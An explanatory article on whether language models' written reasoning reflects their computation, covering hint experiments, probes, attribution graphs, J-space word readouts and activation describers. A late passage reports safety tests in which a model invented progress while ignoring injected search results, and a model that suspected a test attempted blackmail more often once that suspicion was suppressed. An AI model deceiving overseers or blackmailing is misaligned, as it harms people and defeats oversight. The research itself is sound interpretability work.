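If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning mentions this in 60% of them, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all prompts. In all 15 models tested, the reasoning mentioned the decision to follow the preference less often when the preference came from a file than from a message, and less often when the model had to infer it. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for files than for messages, even though the preference was worded identically.

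Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this difference in seven of them and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because unstated adoption rose for messages too.

Gema and colleagues then asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect answers that followed a preference. It reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer added 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the message, and nothing detectable when it was in a file. A weaker detector gained slightly more, about 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. So the reasoning contained some information about the preference's influence, but little that a capable reader couldn't get from the answer.

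Models' explanations can also fail when no cue has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research in which models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and wrote reasoning to support each answer. At least one of those arguments must be faulty, though the contradiction doesn't show what produced the answers.

A model's hidden activations can reveal more than its written reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes on activations from before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the entire reasoning, and probes on activations from after the reasoning did better. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) goes beyond prediction by testing the hint's route through the network. It replaces the outputs of individual attention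 heads, the components that move information between words, with their outputs for the same question without the hint, and counts how often the model returns to the right answer.

### When the answer depends on the writing

Defenders of written reasoning object that hint experiments test it on tasks where the model needs it least. A model can adopt an answer attributed to a professor in a single pass through its layers, without writing anything about the hint. A long calculation may need more sequential steps than the network has layers, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

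One way to test whether a model relies on its written steps is to insert an error into them and see whether the rest of the text follows it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method, and according to its subtitle, task difficulty shapes the causal role of the reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also reports that written steps had a stronger effect on the answer in problems that required more computation and in models tuned for reasoning.

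Reading the chain of thought is useful when a model plans a long task, because a plan that it has to write down is hard to hide. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, because a model can produce "approve" or "refuse" without written steps. Her case is therefore closer to the hint experiments than to a long calculation. Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the written version may be incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes multi-step maths problems in which models made a mistake in writing but still reached the right answer, apparently by correcting the mistake internally without writing the correction down.

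### How a model adds 36 and 59

The clearest published case of a language model's explanation differing from its computation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

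The team traced the calculation with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. This tool approximates what the layers compute using a large set of features that people can label, then draws a graph of which features raised or lowered which others. For this sum, the graph showed two parallel routes. One worked with rough sizes and estimated a total of about 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and behaved like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1.

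A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original network, because the readable features only approximate its layers, so the researchers tested it on the model itself. The feature for "6 + 9" was also active in texts that never mention addition, for example where the model had to work out a journal volume's year from the volume number. When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated the one for a different pair of digits, the predicted number changed accordingly. They also confirmed that the model used the same features when they asked for the sum in conversation, so the explanation and the traced calculation were about the same answer.

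The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and separately learned to add by having to predict numbers. The explanation it gave is a correct method for getting 95, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the mismatch. This is one example from a small model. The team found that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the rest may not be as clear.

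### Words the model is ready to use

Tracing a single answer takes a lot of work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, presents a quicker way to turn hidden activations into words. It starts from the effect of a small change in a middle layer on the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The researchers measured this effect at many positions in 1,000 texts and averaged it into a table J. For an activation h, they then calculate

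word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores, norm rescales the list of numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If a word scores high, the activation would make the model more likely to write it, now or later, in an average context. Averaging separates a general tendency to use a word from the activation's effect in one particular sentence.

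For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a high score to "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers swapped the activation's readings along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

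Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the part of an activation that a few such word directions can reproduce. They also found directions for the unstated step by a separate method, comparing average activations, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%. The inside part thus had most of the effect on the answer, even though it accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation in these directions.

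The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations in any layer. That figure doesn't measure its share of the computation, since a small component can have a large effect. Experiments on what the model can do without the J-space are more informative. Given a Spanish passage, the model named Spanish as its language. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, the model named French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have had another record of the language that the swap didn't change.

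The researchers also deleted the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over many layers, the model became nearly unable to answer questions with an unstated middle step. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which supports the claim that models rely on their written reasoning in such tasks. The deletions barely affected its ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative, or to answer multiple-choice questions from one of the tests that Young used. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space "is not involved in most of what a language model does".

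Sorting applicants into "approve" and "refuse" may be more like these unaffected tasks than like the spider question. If so, the word scores could omit the reason for the decision, just as the written reasoning can. Nobody has tested this on credit decisions, and the researchers say they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

The readout sometimes contains things that the reply leaves out. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Its reply left out the results and described invented progress instead, while the readout at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". These words suggest that the model had registered the results as a trick, but they don't prove that it left the results out for that reason.

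The researchers also intervened in another test, which tempted Sonnet 4.5 to commit blackmail. In 71% of runs, the model wrote that the scenario was a test. Deleting internal directions for words such as "fictional" reduced this to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In this case, the model's written reasoning mentioned something that did affect its behaviour.

A list of words also doesn't show how the words combine. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that active concepts for "kill" and "humans" could belong to "kill humans" or to "don't kill humans". He adds that a system may represent that lenders often refuse members of some group, or it may have the goal of refusing them. "Group", "loan" and "refuse" could score highly in both cases, and the applicant's complaint depends on which case applies. Gurnee and colleagues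 acknowledge this limitation. They also report that the method has trouble with concepts that need more than one token, that its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and that they can't make sense of some later readouts.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues apply a similar projection to every token of a chain of thought and track how the resulting words change from layer to layer. They train a classifier on these traces to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

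### Models trained to describe activations

Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. The simplest inserts an activation into the same model while it processes a new prompt, such as a request to describe something, and lets the model continue the text. Barez and colleagues distinguish this from LatentQA, which trains a language model to describe activations. The researcher gives the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and records its activations. The describing model receives these activations without the instruction and learns to answer questions such as "How will the assistant speak?" Because the correct answer comes from the instruction, the researcher can generate as many training examples as she likes.

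A third method, the natural-language autoencoder, needs no such questions. One model turns an activation into text, and another reconstructs the activation from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the activation's information the text must contain. But a human reader could still misunderstand the text, because the two models could come to use an ordinary phrase as a code for something else. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods risk confabulation, meaning fluent descriptions with no basis in the activations.

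To test a describer, researchers need facts about the target model that they already know and that the describer can't guess. They can plant such facts in the model, as others planted watermarks in bird photographs, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues did this in *Activation Oracles* (2025). In one task, the target model had learned to give clues to a secret word without stating it, and the describer had to name the word from the model's activations. The best describers matched or beat earlier methods that use the model's internals on all four main tasks, and matched or beat the best method of any kind on three. The describers also recovered facts that target models had learned in extra training, although their own training had included no activations from models trained in this way.

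Easier tests of a describer, a model that puts another model's activations into words, can be misleading. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues showed that a describer can do well on several common benchmarks without access to the target model's internals. If the activation comes from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, a describer that recovers the words "Eiffel Tower" can add "Paris" from its own training, whether or not the target model represents the tower's location. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describer instead of the target. If a bank used a describer on its credit model, an activation that encodes only a Riverside address might produce the description that the model represents the applicant as poor, because texts about such districts often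 mention poverty.

The bank could compare the describer with another language model that sees only the application. It could also check whether the description predicts what happens when the application changes. *Would this change your answer?* used the second kind of check to judge explanations, and found that interpretability tools gave no improvement for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, even when the model reasoned in writing. If the describer passed both checks, the bank would have learned something about its own model that it could not have learned from the application and general knowledge.
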